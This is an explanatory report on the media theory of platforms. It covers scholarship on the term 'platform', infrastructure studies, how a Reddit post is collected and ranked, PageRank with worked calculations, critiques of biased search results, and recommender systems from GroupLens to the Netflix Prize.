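# Media theory of platforms, from web search and social media to generative AI

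## What a platform is, and how it collects, connects and recommends

The media theory of platforms is the part of media studies that deals with online services that carry what other people publish. These include search engines such as Google, social networks such as Facebook, video sites such as YouTube and discussion forums such as Reddit. Since about 2022, some scholars in the field have turned to chatbots and image generators, which companies trained on much of the material people had published on those older services.

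A medium is a means of storing or passing on what people express, such as print, radio or film. In this report, a platform is an online service on which others publish, search, buy or build, and whose owner sets the rules and the ranking. Newspapers and broadcasters employ or commission most of the people whose work they carry, but platforms mostly do not. User-generated content is anything people post on a platform without working for it, including text, pictures, video, links and ratings.

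A large platform holds far more material than anyone could see. At the end of March 2026, Reddit counted more than 25 billion posts and comments on its site and about 127 million daily users. A service of that size has to choose what each visitor sees first. It orders items using ranking signals, which are recorded traces such as a link, a like or the time someone spent watching. A recommender system is software that predicts from such traces which items a particular person will want or respond to, and shows those first.

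### Why companies call themselves platforms

The word "platform" came from computing. According to Helmond and van der Vlist (2024), it gained ground in the industry in the late 1990s as a name for the layers of hardware and software on which developers build applications, such as Microsoft Windows. After the dot-com crash, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly promoted the phrase "Web 2.0" and applied "platform" to the network as a whole. In 2007 the software entrepreneur Marc Andreessen objected to this looser usage. He argued that a platform must be programmable and told his readers to ignore anyone who used the word for something that wasn't.

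The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2010), in *The politics of ‘platforms’*, asked why the looser usage was prevailing anyway. He read the press releases, blog posts and policy statements of YouTube and Google. A few months after Google bought it in October 2006, YouTube, which had been describing itself to the press as a website, a service and a community, added that it was a "distribution platform" for creators and advertisers. Gillespie traced the word's appeal to its older meanings. He sorted the 15 uses listed in the Oxford English Dictionary into four groups: computing, architectural, figurative and political. The architectural sense, a raised level surface for people or things to stand on, is the oldest. In the figurative sense, a first job can be a platform for a career. The political sense began with the stage where a candidate spoke and moved to the beliefs the candidate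 announced from it. Nearly all these uses share the idea of a flat surface, open to anyone, that supports an activity without steering it.

YouTube needed the goodwill of several groups at once, and Gillespie's central claim is that the word "platform" suited each of them. By calling itself a platform, YouTube could offer amateurs a way to speak without a gatekeeper, advertisers a new place to market their products, and film studios and record labels a new way to reach audiences, while presenting itself to policymakers as a neutral host. These offers conflicted. YouTube's revenue came almost entirely from advertising, but most advertisers did not want to appear beside amateur video, and press reports that Gillespie cites put the share of its US streams carrying ads at 9 percent. Using the same word for every audience let the company make all these offers without mentioning the conflicts between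 them.

The choice of noun had legal stakes. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute, limits a service's liability for its users' copyright violations if the service acts as a neutral distributor, does not know of the specific violation and makes reasonable efforts to intervene once it does. YouTube claimed this protection when the media company Viacom sued it for responding too slowly to complaints and profiting from the delay. Viacom's court papers typically called YouTube a "distributor", which suggests that its lawyers also thought the vocabulary mattered. But Congress passed the act in 1998, years before YouTube existed, so the word "platform" cannot have created the protection. At most it helped YouTube look like the kind of business Congress meant to protect. Gillespie has good evidence of how companies talked, but less evidence about whether lawmakers or users believed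 them.

When Gillespie returned to the subject in 2017, people were also applying the word "platform" to Uber and Airbnb. *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited* (Gillespie, 2017) lists four things that someone who pictures a flat surface is likely to overlook. First, the services are not flat, since their main business is to sort and channel information. Second, their users form many communities, some of them hostile to each other. Third, the owners bear some responsibility for what happens on their sites, which is easy to miss because people don't hold a train platform responsible for its passengers. Fourth, the space under a real platform is empty, but a social media service depends on the labour of a great many people who design its algorithms and remove prohibited posts.

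### Platforms as infrastructure

A second line of research starts from infrastructure, meaning a shared system, such as a power grid or road network, that other activities depend on. Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, whose 1996 article shaped much of this research, held that scholars should ask when something is an infrastructure rather than what an infrastructure is, because a system becomes one as people come to take it for granted. In *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2023) draws on them for the factors that matter: how far the system reaches, whether it embodies shared standards, how habitual its use has become, and whether people notice it only when it breaks down.

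Cohen adds that infrastructure shapes the activity it carries. Her example is the toll road, which few drivers think of as the result of someone's decision. Traffic flows differently when sensors charge drivers at full speed than when every car has to stop at a booth, and over the years planners rebuild the roads around the faster pattern.

Research on platforms and research on infrastructure began separately. Jean-Christophe Plantin, Carl Lagoze, Paul Edwards and Christian Sandvig brought them together in *Infrastructure studies meet platform studies in the age of Google and Facebook* (2016, in print 2018). They argued that infrastructure studies suits shared, widely accessible systems of the type that governments often provide or regulate in the public interest, while platform studies better captures how a digital service both enables and constrains expression. From case studies of the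 open Web, Facebook and Google, they concluded that scholars now need both, because platform services have taken on characteristics of infrastructure, and companies and public bodies build or reorganise infrastructures on the model of platforms.

Cohen's account of software development kits helps explain how platforms' data collection and rules spread into other sites, a process scholars call "platformization". A platform company gives these ready-made pieces of code to other developers, who use them to build apps for the platform or to let people log in elsewhere with their platform account. Developers who adopt a kit save work, but they also come to depend on the company and take on part of its data-driven business model. One company's search box or feed can also become the main way people reach the Web, which no company owns.

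Plantin (2020), in *Platform Logic and the Infrastructural Power of Tech Giants*, made a more literal version of the argument by pointing to the investments of Alphabet, Facebook and Microsoft in data centres, undersea cables and telecommunication networks. Ownership of cables is easier to establish than the earlier claim, which rests on how much people depend on a service, and that varies. When Facebook goes down, a shop that finds all its customers there loses its infrastructure, while someone who looks at holiday photographs on it once a month loses very little. This matters for policy because calling a service infrastructure suggests that governments should regulate it like a utility, a conclusion that needs a separate argument.

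### What happens to a forum post

Suppose someone asks on Reddit why a dishwasher will not drain. The question goes to a community about home repair, one of more than 100,000 active communities on Reddit, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators.

The service first collects the post. Its software writes the text to a database with the author's account name, the time and the community. It also adds the post to an index, which records for each word the posts that contain it, so that a search for "dishwasher" can find the question without scanning the whole archive. It then logs who opens the post and how they vote. The user wrote the post unpaid, while paid engineers built the database and decided which data to keep. An index also helps people other than searchers. YouTube's Content ID tool, as Gillespie described it in 2010, let copyright owners find matches to their recordings automatically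 and issue takedown notices. Warner Music Group sent thousands of these notices in December 2008 and January 2009, some to musicians who had filmed themselves playing along with a record.

Platforms also decide what to remove from what they collect. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a filing with the state of California for the first half of 2024, the company's safety teams enforce a policy for the whole site, while the users who create and maintain a community set and enforce its particular rules. Reddit says that in a recent reporting period these volunteers removed over 81 million posts and comments, with automated systems handling 68.6 percent of the removals and people handling the remaining 25 million or so by hand. Many of the removed posts were harmless, including some that were off topic or in the wrong format. The dishwasher question, for example, might be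 removed because its title lacked a model number.

The 68.6 percent figure can mislead because one of the tools behind it, Automoderator, repeats decisions that people have already made. It looks for words, phrases or patterns that moderators have specified, sometimes for years after those moderators have left. "Semi-automated" here means that algorithms do part of the work and people do the rest, as users, paid moderators and raters, or engineers. The proportions can change. Android Authority (2026) reported that Reddit had tested a tool in over 700 communities that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. Moderators choose whether the tool flags a suspected violation for review or removes it. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, also combines automated spam detection on its own forum with moderators who review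 flagged posts.

The post gathers connections while it stays up. Its author connected it to a community by posting it there. Each reply connects it to another person, and one reply may link to the manufacturer's manual. A blogger may link to the discussion from outside, and Google's founders built their search ranking on links of that kind. Software can also compute connections that nobody intended, such as between two discussions that the same people tend to read. On services where people befriend or follow each other, the record of who is connected to whom is called the social graph. Users make most of these connections while doing something else. Paid designers decide which connections are possible by including or omitting features such as reply buttons and votes.

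Finally, the service recommends the post to some readers and not to others. The software might estimate a 20 percent chance that a woman who has read a dozen repair discussions this month will open it, and a 1 percent chance for a man who reads only about football. If the feed ranks posts by that estimate, the question appears near the top for her and hundreds of places down for him, where he will never scroll. Working systems combine many such estimates, and paid staff choose what the combination should aim for. According to Cohen, platforms order their feeds partly in response to what users ask for and partly to keep them engaged, since engaged users generate data that the company can turn into money. Clicks, shares and the social networks in which people share are especially valuable for this purpose. On Reddit, users' votes have long moved posts up and down the page, but the company told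 investors on its February earnings call that it was using AI and machine learning to make feeds more personalised (Reddit, 2026).

Platforms can use ranking to make posts less visible without removing them. In 2008 YouTube announced that it would demote sexually suggestive or profane videos on pages such as "Most Viewed". The videos stayed on the site, but a list that appeared to record viewers' choices now also reflected the company's. People may also edit such lists by hand. Gillespie recalls the dispute that followed when it emerged that journalism graduates might have curated Facebook's list of trending topics. He takes the surprise as a sign that the public hardly expected people to be involved at all. Cohen thinks that lawyers in American debates about online speech focus too much on who owns a service and which posts it takes down, and neglect the patterns that ranking produces. A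 count of removals, such as Reddit's 81 million, doesn't include posts that stayed up but reached nobody.

### Four questions for later systems

The example yields four questions to ask of any later system: what does it collect, what does it connect, what does it recommend, and who does the work? These questions are a way to organize separate works, and are no single author's theory. Gillespie was writing about a word, Plantin and his co-authors about two research traditions, and Cohen about the law of speech. Helmond and van der Vlist treat "platform" as a concept that crosses several disciplines, which do not all mean the same thing by it.

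Systems differ in how they collect, connect and recommend. A search engine collects pages whose authors never signed up for it. A chatbot may reply with text that no user posted, which is one reason scholars disagree over whether generative AI is a platform. The three operations also overlap. When a reader votes for the dishwasher question, Reddit collects a piece of data, connects that reader to the post, and gains a reason to recommend the post to someone else.

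## Web search from 1996: links counted as recommendations

A web search engine copies pages from across the Web, records how they link to one another, and lists some of them when someone types a query.

In the mid-1990s people had two main ways of finding a web page. Directories such as Yahoo! employed editors to sort sites by subject, while search engines such as AltaVista copied pages automatically and searched them for the words in a query. According to *What is PageRank?*, an article in the online journal *Kairos*, the automatic engines covered more of the Web but lacked the directory editors' judgements of quality. Google brought back some of that human judgement by treating each link on the Web as a recommendation by whoever had made it. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, began the project in 1996 as doctoral students at Stanford.

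### Crawling, indexing and ranking

A crawler is a program that fetches a web page, adds any new links on it to a list and moves on to the next address. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Brin and Page described a prototype of Google that collected 24 million pages this way in about nine days. The crawler connected to more than half a million servers, and many of the people who ran them had never come across one. Almost every day someone emailed to ask how Brin and Page had liked their site. Other people wrote on their pages that the material was under copyright and should not be indexed, but the crawler could not interpret these notices. It collected pages by default, and owners who objected had to know about the robots exclusion protocol, a convention for telling crawlers in machine-readable form which pages to leave alone.

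The engine then builds an index of words, like Reddit's index of posts. Google's index recorded each word's position on the page, capitalisation and relative font size. It also filed the text of each link under the page the link pointed to. If many sites use the words "dishwasher manual" to link to a scanned leaflet, a search for those words can find the leaflet even though the scan contains no machine-readable text. Google could also list some pages that its crawler had never visited, because other people had described them in links.

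The prototype ranked pages when a query arrived. For a single word, it counted how often the word appeared in each kind of place, such as titles, link text and ordinary print, multiplied each count by a weight for that kind of place, and added up the results. The effect of repetition tapered off, and after a certain point it added nothing to a page's score. For longer queries, the prototype also favoured pages on which the words stood close together. Finally, it combined this word score with PageRank, a score for the page's importance that did not depend on the query.

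Earlier engines had relied only on the words on a page. This made them easy to manipulate, because whoever writes a page controls every word on it. A travel agent could repeat "cheap flights" a hundred times, or put the phrase in description fields that visitors never see. Brin and Page reported that people were abusing any such hidden text, and that numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. The potential profit grew as the web became more commercial, with .com addresses rising from 1.5 percent of web servers in 1993 to over 60 percent in 1997. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial search engines listed its own search page in the first ten results for its name. On one popular engine, the top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke of the day.

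### How PageRank works

Links gave Brin and Page evidence that a page's author could not simply type in. They defined a page's score by the scores of the pages that link to it. In its usual form, the formula for a page A is:

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and N is the number of pages in the collection. The damping factor d lies between 0 and 1, and Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page with a high score and few outgoing links adds the most to A's score. In their 1998 paper, Brin and Page left out the division by N, so the scores add up to N, not to 1 as they stated, but the order of the pages is the same either way.

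Brin and Page also explained PageRank intuitively, by describing a surfer who starts on a random page and keeps clicking random links, never using the back button. Occasionally the surfer gets bored and jumps to a random page in the collection. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85 percent of the time and jumps the other 15 percent. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there after a long time.

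Suppose the Web has three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page's score depends on the others' scores, so a computer starts by giving every page the same score, here 1/3, and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. Random jumps contribute 0.15/3, or 0.05, to each page's new score. In the first round, C also receives 0.85 times the sum of half of A's score and all of B's, for a total of 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.333) = 0.475.

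| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C ranks first because both of the other pages link to it, and B passes its score only to C. A is a close second with only one incoming link, because that link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to no other page. B also has one incoming link, but it gets only half of the score that A passes on. A plain count of links would have ranked A and B equally.

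Page owners can still cheat. Suppose B's owner sets up ten new pages, each with a single link to B. Nobody links to these pages, so they have only the small score they get from random jumps, but together they raise B from 55 percent of A's score to 79 percent. Search engineers call such a cluster a link farm. Brin and Page suggested a variant in which the bored surfer jumps only to a chosen page or group of pages. A farm that no other page links to would then have no score to pass on. They thought this could make it nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately, though someone would have to choose the group.

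### The people in the ranking

Most of what PageRank measures comes from the people who make links. The program does not have to understand a page to rank it, and the sociologist Elena Esposito later described search as a machine using judgements that people had already made. In the 1990s most people who made links did so for their own readers, without thinking about search engines, but that changed once links affected a page's position in search results.

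Search engine optimisation is the business of getting pages to rank higher. It includes harmless or even helpful work, such as giving a page a clear title, but also buying links and building link farms. Since late 2007 Google has penalised sites that sell links. Other people have manipulated rankings for fun or for politics. In a "Google bomb", many site owners link to the same page using the same words, so that it appears in searches for a phrase it does not contain. Bloggers did this to George W. Bush's official biography with the phrase "miserable failure".

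Searchers also influence rankings. Granka (2010), in *The Politics of Search*, explained that engines learn from clicks, from how long people spend reading a page and from how they reword a query. If the third result attracts more clicks than the two above it, the engine may move it up. Granka was researching user experience at Google as well as working at Stanford, so she knew these methods first-hand. She wrote that Google's ranking used over 200 signals by 2008, and thought that critics overestimated how much PageRank contributed to it.

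Someone has to decide how much each signal counts, which Brin and Page called "something of a black art". In their prototype, trusted users could rate search results, and the system saved the ratings. When Brin and Page changed the ranking formula, they could check the new results against all the earlier ratings. Google later turned this into paid work. Contractors hire quality raters, who follow long public guidelines to judge how good a page is and how well it meets the need behind a query. Google's engineers use these ratings to decide whether a proposed change to the ranking is an improvement. A low rating therefore does not directly lower that page's position, but the raters influence the formula that ranks all pages.

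### Exclusion, advertising and rent

The philosophical and political literature on search began with the engines of the 1990s. In *Shaping the web*, which first appeared in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites, and certain types of site, in favour of others, partly by design and partly by accident. A page could be excluded because no crawler fetched it or because it ranked too low for anyone to find it. On crawling, they cited a 1999 study by Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles, who estimated that no engine they tested had indexed more than about 16 percent of the Web. On ranking, they examined the criteria of the day, which they thought favoured popular, wealthy and powerful sites.

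Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum doubted that competition would solve this. They expected searchers to click the first useful result and stop, which would give engines little reason to offer anything beyond popular taste. They called for public oversight of search engines and disclosure of the rules engines use to index and rank pages. Their figures on coverage soon became outdated as indexes grew, but their argument about ranking does not depend on them, because few people read past the first page of results, however complete the index is.

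Google's founders, Brin and Page, had already identified another source of bias in an appendix to their 1998 paper, where they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". The top result for "cellular phone" on their prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. An engine that sold phone advertisements, they wrote, would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also described a major engine that did not return a large airline's home page for searches of the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that query, which a better engine would have made unnecessary. Brin and Page wanted a competitive search engine that was transparent and in the academic realm, but Google went on to make most of its money from advertising.

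Critics soon criticised PageRank itself. The activist Daniel Brandt, whose complaints Diaz recounts in a thesis on Google, called it "uniquely tyrannical" because it favoured large, established sites over newer, independent and often more relevant ones. In *Google's PageRank Algorithm*, the Italian theorist Matteo Pasquinelli (2009) traced Google's power to the way PageRank turns other people's linking into value. He thought most critics were wrong to treat Google mainly as a Big Brother that watches its users.

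Pasquinelli adapts Marx's distinction between use value and exchange value by adding a network value, which comes from how widely something circulates and what connects to it. People create network value for free whenever they link to a page. Google measures it, sells advertising beside the search results, and keeps the income. Pasquinelli therefore calls Google a rentier, someone who lives by charging for access to a resource that others made. Stanford, which owned the patent, licensed it to Google for 1.8 million shares and sold those shares in 2005 for 336 million dollars. The people who made the links received none of this money, although they did get a free search engine that sent them visitors.

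Pasquinelli's evidence is the design of the algorithm, which he reads as a diagram of a wider economy. The Institute of Network Cultures (2009) recorded two objections in *Matteo Pasquinelli*, its report of a talk he gave that November. The first was that only the fairly small group of people who publish on the Web make links, so it is doubtful whether PageRank draws on a "common intellect". The second was that Google also has other ways of ranking pages, including human evaluators. Granka's account of clicks partly answers the first objection, since everyone who searches contributes something to the ranking. But it also strengthens the second, because clicks are not part of PageRank. Pasquinelli's claim therefore holds up better for Google's ranking in general than for PageRank.

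He had called for a political economy of PageRank, and fifteen years later Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, still found little analysis of the kind. Their own framework centres on the commodification of links. Once links can raise a page's rank, people start to buy and sell them, and a paid link is weak evidence of what its author thinks of the page.

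### Where PageRank came from

In *What is in PageRank?*, the media scholar Bernhard Rieder (2012) examined the assumptions behind the PageRank formula. He read two papers and two US patents on the algorithm and followed their references back to the 1930s. One line of references led to sociometry, the measurement of relations within groups. Its founder, Jacob Moreno, asked people in schools and factories to name those they liked best or admired most. Extrapolating from the answers of girls at a reform school in New York State, he estimated that if each of New York City's seven million residents made five choices, more than a million people would remain unchosen.

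In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz objected that Moreno's counting of votes measured popularity and failed to "pick out the real leaders". Katz proposed that a choice should count for more if it came from someone whom others had chosen. Librarians and historians of science arrived at a similar idea by studying citations. In 1963 Eugene Garfield's institute published the Science Citation Index, with 1.4 million citations on magnetic tape, and Garfield later used such data to rank journals by the average number of citations their articles received. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin improved on this by giving more weight to citations from prestigious journals and dividing by the number of references a journal gives out. Rieder observes that their measure, with a damping factor added, is essentially PageRank. Edmund Landau had suggested the underlying mathematics in 1895 for deciding chess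 tournaments.

Rieder argues that a ranking like Google's was not inevitable, and his best evidence is HITS, an algorithm that Jon Kleinberg published at nearly the same time. HITS first finds the pages that match a query and only then uses the links among them to calculate which are authorities, so a site can have high authority on one subject and little on another. It also gives separate scores to authorities and to "hubs", the pages that link to many good authorities. PageRank gives each page one score for every subject, so a famous site keeps its advantage even on subjects outside its expertise. But Google could calculate PageRank in advance, whereas HITS has to repeat its calculation for every query, which takes far more computing. A single score per page is also easy to reuse, and developers of language models later did so when they chose pages for training.

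Rieder found another choice in the damping factor. When it is low, a page's score depends mostly on the links that point straight to it, so many small sites acting together can change the order. Raising it lets a page's status affect the scores of pages many links away, and one link from a powerful page can outweigh many from obscure ones. When Rieder lowered the factor on a small, randomly generated network, a page with a single incoming link slipped down and a page with six rose to the top. The effect depends on the network. In the three-page example above, lowering the factor to 0.5 brings the scores closer together, at 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38, without changing their order. Rieder calls Google's setting of 0.85 largely conservative, because the resulting ranking reflects the existing hierarchy and then sends still more visitors to the pages at the top.

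Counting links as recommendations relies on what Rieder calls the "innocence of the link", the assumption that people link to pages because they think well of them. PageRank shows a meritocracy if that is true, but a plutocracy if money drives linking. Rieder cannot tell from the formula alone which of these the Web is, and he did not study the full search engine, which uses many other signals.

### Racist and sexist results

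Safiya Umoja Noble, a scholar of information studies, began her analysis with the results that search engines return. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) she describes searching Google for "black girls" in 2011 and finding a pornographic site at the top of the results. Over several years she collected more examples, both her own and other people's. Image searches for "three black teenagers" brought up police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" brought up cheerful stock photographs. She also discusses Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. Roof wrote that he had searched for "black on white crime" and that the first site he came to belonged to a white supremacist organisation.

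Noble argues that such results follow from a commercial system. Pornography companies had the money and skill to optimise their pages for words that describe Black girls, who had no comparable means of competing for those words. This is the exclusion that Introna and Nissenbaum had described, but here it disadvantaged a group of people as well as a type of site. By 2012 Google had changed its ranking so that pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls", but Noble found that searches for Latina and Asian girls still produced it.

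Her evidence consists of individual searches, many of which drew attention because their results were shocking. They show that these results appeared, but not how common they were among billions of searches. Results also change from month to month and may differ between users, so few of hers can be reproduced today. Even so, a girl who typed those words in 2011 saw that page, which an average over all queries would have hidden.

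### The defence of ranking

Granka wrote her article as a reply to Introna and Nissenbaum ten years on. By 2008 the Web held a trillion documents, and millions of them might contain the words of a given query. Nobody can read that many, so something has to select which ones people see. She compares a search engine with a newspaper editor and finds the engine less arbitrary, because it applies one set of rules to every page while the editor decides case by case. She likens clicks to a democratic vote for the pages people find useful. *Does Google shape what we know?*, a section of a book on the Internet, goes further, arguing that other media provide the content of people's attention and Google merely channels it. On this view, an algorithm is in control, but its users determine what it produces. That description suits a list of links better than the written answers that search engines now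 also give.

The critics can accept that some selection is unavoidable. Introna and Nissenbaum did not ask for an unranked Web, and Rieder's comparison with HITS shows that engineers had more than one workable way to rank. The claim that links pool many people's judgements is harder to answer, because it is partly true. PageRank produced better results than counting words. But the pool leaves out everyone who does not publish, gives some judgements far more weight than others, and includes links that people bought. Noble adds that even a faithful record of what many people click can be degrading to a minority, who will always be outvoted.

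Granka also cites experiments in which researchers secretly reversed the order of Google's results. Users then spent longer looking, clicked on more results and more often chose one from further down, which she takes as evidence that people judge for themselves. But in a 2007 study from the same line of research, by Bing Pan, Granka and others, students still strongly preferred results near the top even when the summaries there were less relevant. Position itself therefore affects what people click, so clicks partly reflect the engine's existing ranking.

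In 2010 Granka complained that researchers had not identified specific problems caused directly by biased ranking. She wrote that they had measured traffic to the whole Web when they should have looked at diversity within the results for single queries. Noble's searches are the type of evidence she asked for, but they don't show how much of the blame belongs to the ranking and how much to a Web full of pornography and racism, a distinction Granka insists on. Yet Google's correction in 2012 shows that the same Web could produce a different first page.

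The two sides come closest on secrecy. Granka says that publishing the exact ranking weights would help spammers much more than searchers, who would rarely consult them, and the history of link farms supports her. But she accepts that some disclosure or regulation could help stop an engine from passing off paid placements as ordinary results. Brin and Page warned in 1998 that an engine could add a small bonus for friendly companies and subtract a little from competitors, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. An inspector with confidential access to the ranking could look for such changes without revealing the weights to spammers.

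## Recommender systems and social media feeds up to 2015

Recommender systems, which other researchers were developing in the same years as PageRank, show different people different things and need no query. A search engine lists results only after someone types a query, and PageRank gives a page the same score whoever is searching. Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts how one person will react to an item from how other people have reacted to it.

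### Ratings from like-minded strangers

The research laboratory Xerox PARC built the first collaborative filter, Tapestry, in the early 1990s to cope with too much email. According to Zhou's *Operational Mediation* (2025), users could mark a document as important, and their colleagues could then ask for everything a named person had marked or at least three people had forwarded. This suited a single laboratory, where people knew whose judgement they trusted.

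*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) extended the idea to strangers. Its system was for Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards that then had more than 8,000 groups and carried about 100 megabytes of new text a day. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5 under a pseudonym. A server identified readers who had agreed in the past and, on the assumption that they would probably agree again, predicted a score for each article a reader had not yet opened.

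In the worked example, two readers, Ken and Lee, have rated the same four articles. Ken gave them 1, 5, 2 and 4, and Lee gave them 4, 2, 5 and 1. Their correlation, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1, is −0.8, so they nearly always disagree. Ken's correlation with a third reader, Meg, is 1. All three average 3 on the articles they have in common. Lee gives a new article 2, one below average, and Meg gives it 5, two above. To predict Ken's rating, the server multiplies each difference by that reader's correlation with Ken, adds the results (0.8 + 2 = 2.8) and divides by the sum of the correlations, ignoring their signs (0.8 + 1 = 1.8). That gives 1.56, which it adds to Ken's average to get 4.56. Lee's low rating raises the prediction because Ken tends to like what Lee dislikes.

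Paul Resnick and his colleagues also foresaw several problems. Too few people might rate articles, since each reader would do best to wait for other people's ratings before opening anything. In a pilot test with four people, they had to drop a busy film discussion group because nobody was willing to read a quarter of its posts. Early low ratings could also bury a good article, because the readers who would have liked it would never open it and correct the score. And if people read only what similar people recommended, the "global village" might break up into isolated tribes. Resnick and his colleagues thought some splitting was inevitable and even desirable, given how much there was to read, and hoped that people would belong to several groups. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later tested an improved version of the system for seven weeks with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles.

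Amazon had tens of millions of customers, and comparing each one with every other takes a lot of computing, so its engineers compared products instead. *Amazon.com Recommendations. Item-to-item Collaborative Filtering* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) explains that Amazon's software worked out in advance which products tended to have the same buyers. When a customer arrived, the software only had to look up the products that customer had already bought or rated.

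Suppose 100 customers have bought a book on beekeeping, 400 have bought a book on gardening, and 60 have bought both. A common measure of similarity divides the number who bought both by the square root of the product of the two totals, which gives 60/√(100 × 400), or 0.3. A bestselling thriller has 10,000 buyers, and 80 of them also bought the beekeeping book. Its similarity to the beekeeping book is only 80/√(100 × 10,000), or 0.08. More buyers of the beekeeping book bought the thriller than the gardening book, but the thriller scores lower because the measure adjusts for its much larger number of buyers. Amazon could get all this information from purchases, without customers rating anything.

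### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its customers rated films from one to five stars, and its software, Cinematch, used the ratings to suggest other films. That October, Netflix released about 100 million ratings and offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict a further, secret set at least 10 percent more accurately than Cinematch. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, describe the data as a table of some 480,000 customers and 18,000 films, with about 99 percent of its cells empty. Contestants had to predict the missing ratings.

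Less than a month into the contest, a contestant using the name Simon Funk jumped to fourth place with a 3.88 percent improvement, according to a newspaper article that Healy quoted in *Netflix Weirdness* (2008). Funk's approach was a form of matrix factorisation, which became the most popular method in the contest. It describes every film and every customer by a short list of numbers, called factors. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give this formula for the rating that customer u will give film i:

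r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far the film's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and bᵤ is the same for the customer's ratings. The last term measures how well the film suits the customer. To calculate it, the software multiplies each of the film's factors, qᵢ, by the customer's matching factor, pᵤ, and adds up the results.

Yehuda Koren and his co-authors use the example of a critical customer called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than that, and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, so the first estimate is 3.9. Now suppose there are two factors, roughly corresponding to romance and spectacle. *Titanic* has 1.0 for romance and 0.4 for spectacle, while Joe has −0.6 and 0.5. The last term is then (1.0 × −0.6) + (0.4 × 0.5), or −0.4, and the predicted rating is 3.5 stars.

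The software finds the factors itself. It starts with arbitrary numbers, predicts a rating it already has, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. If Joe actually gave *Titanic* 3 stars, the prediction was half a star too high. One small correction might change the film's factors to 1.03 and 0.375 and Joe's to −0.65 and 0.48, which lowers the prediction to 3.41. The software goes through all the known ratings this way many times. A penalty on large factors makes the software less likely to fit chance patterns in the known ratings that would not help predict new ones.

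Netflix scored the entries by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so one large mistake raises the score more than several small ones. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9514 stars on the ratings behind the public leaderboard, and a 10 percent improvement meant reaching 0.8563. Koren's team combined more than a hundred sets of predictions to win progress prizes in 2007, with an improvement of 8.43 percent, and in 2008, together with another team, with 9.46 percent. After a further merger, the team won the grand prize in 2009 as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes his part of the winning entry. A separate set of hidden ratings, with a target of 0.8572, decided the contest. The team reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 percent, which reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star after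 nearly three years of work. A rival team got the same score but submitted it 20 minutes later.

The contest also showed how much a list of ratings can reveal about a person. Netflix had removed customers' names from the data, but in 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings and their approximate dates were enough to single out almost any customer's record, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit.

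### Taste as a calculation

Koren and his co-authors plotted films by the first two factors their software found. The first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at men or teenagers to serious films with strong female leads. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle. The software derived this arrangement entirely from ratings, without data on plots, actors or genres. Some factors improve the predictions even though a person could not put their meaning into words.

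Blake Hallinan and Ted Striphas argue in *Recommended for you* (2016) that the Netflix Prize was an attempt to redefine culture as well as a technical contest. They compare it with three senses of "culture" distinguished by the critic Raymond Williams: intellectual and artistic development, the way of life of a group, and works of art themselves. They argue that the contest overlapped with these senses but also departed from them. In a passage quoted in Culturelink's *A Note on Algorithmic Culture* (2017), they describe a culture whose objects and ideas are "judged independently, in part, of human beings". Contestants only had to predict how many stars a given customer would award *Citizen Kane*, whereas a film critic has to give reasons for admiring it, which other critics can dispute. In *Algorithmic Culture*, Striphas uses the title phrase, which he takes from Alexander Galloway, for the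 wider process in which companies such as Amazon, Google and Facebook bring human thought and expression into large-scale computing.

The Netflix Prize is good evidence of how engineers treated taste when competing for a million dollars, but weaker evidence that anyone else came to think of culture that way. The ratings in the data were still judgements by people who had watched the films. Netflix soon stopped treating accurate predictions as its main goal.

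### Recommenders as traps

Netflix never used the winning entry, which its engineers considered too complex and expensive to run, but it did adopt two simpler methods from the 2007 round. The anthropologist Nick Seaver argues in *Captivating algorithms* (2018) that a change in the business mattered more. By 2009 Netflix was streaming films, and it wanted recommendations that would keep subscribers watching.

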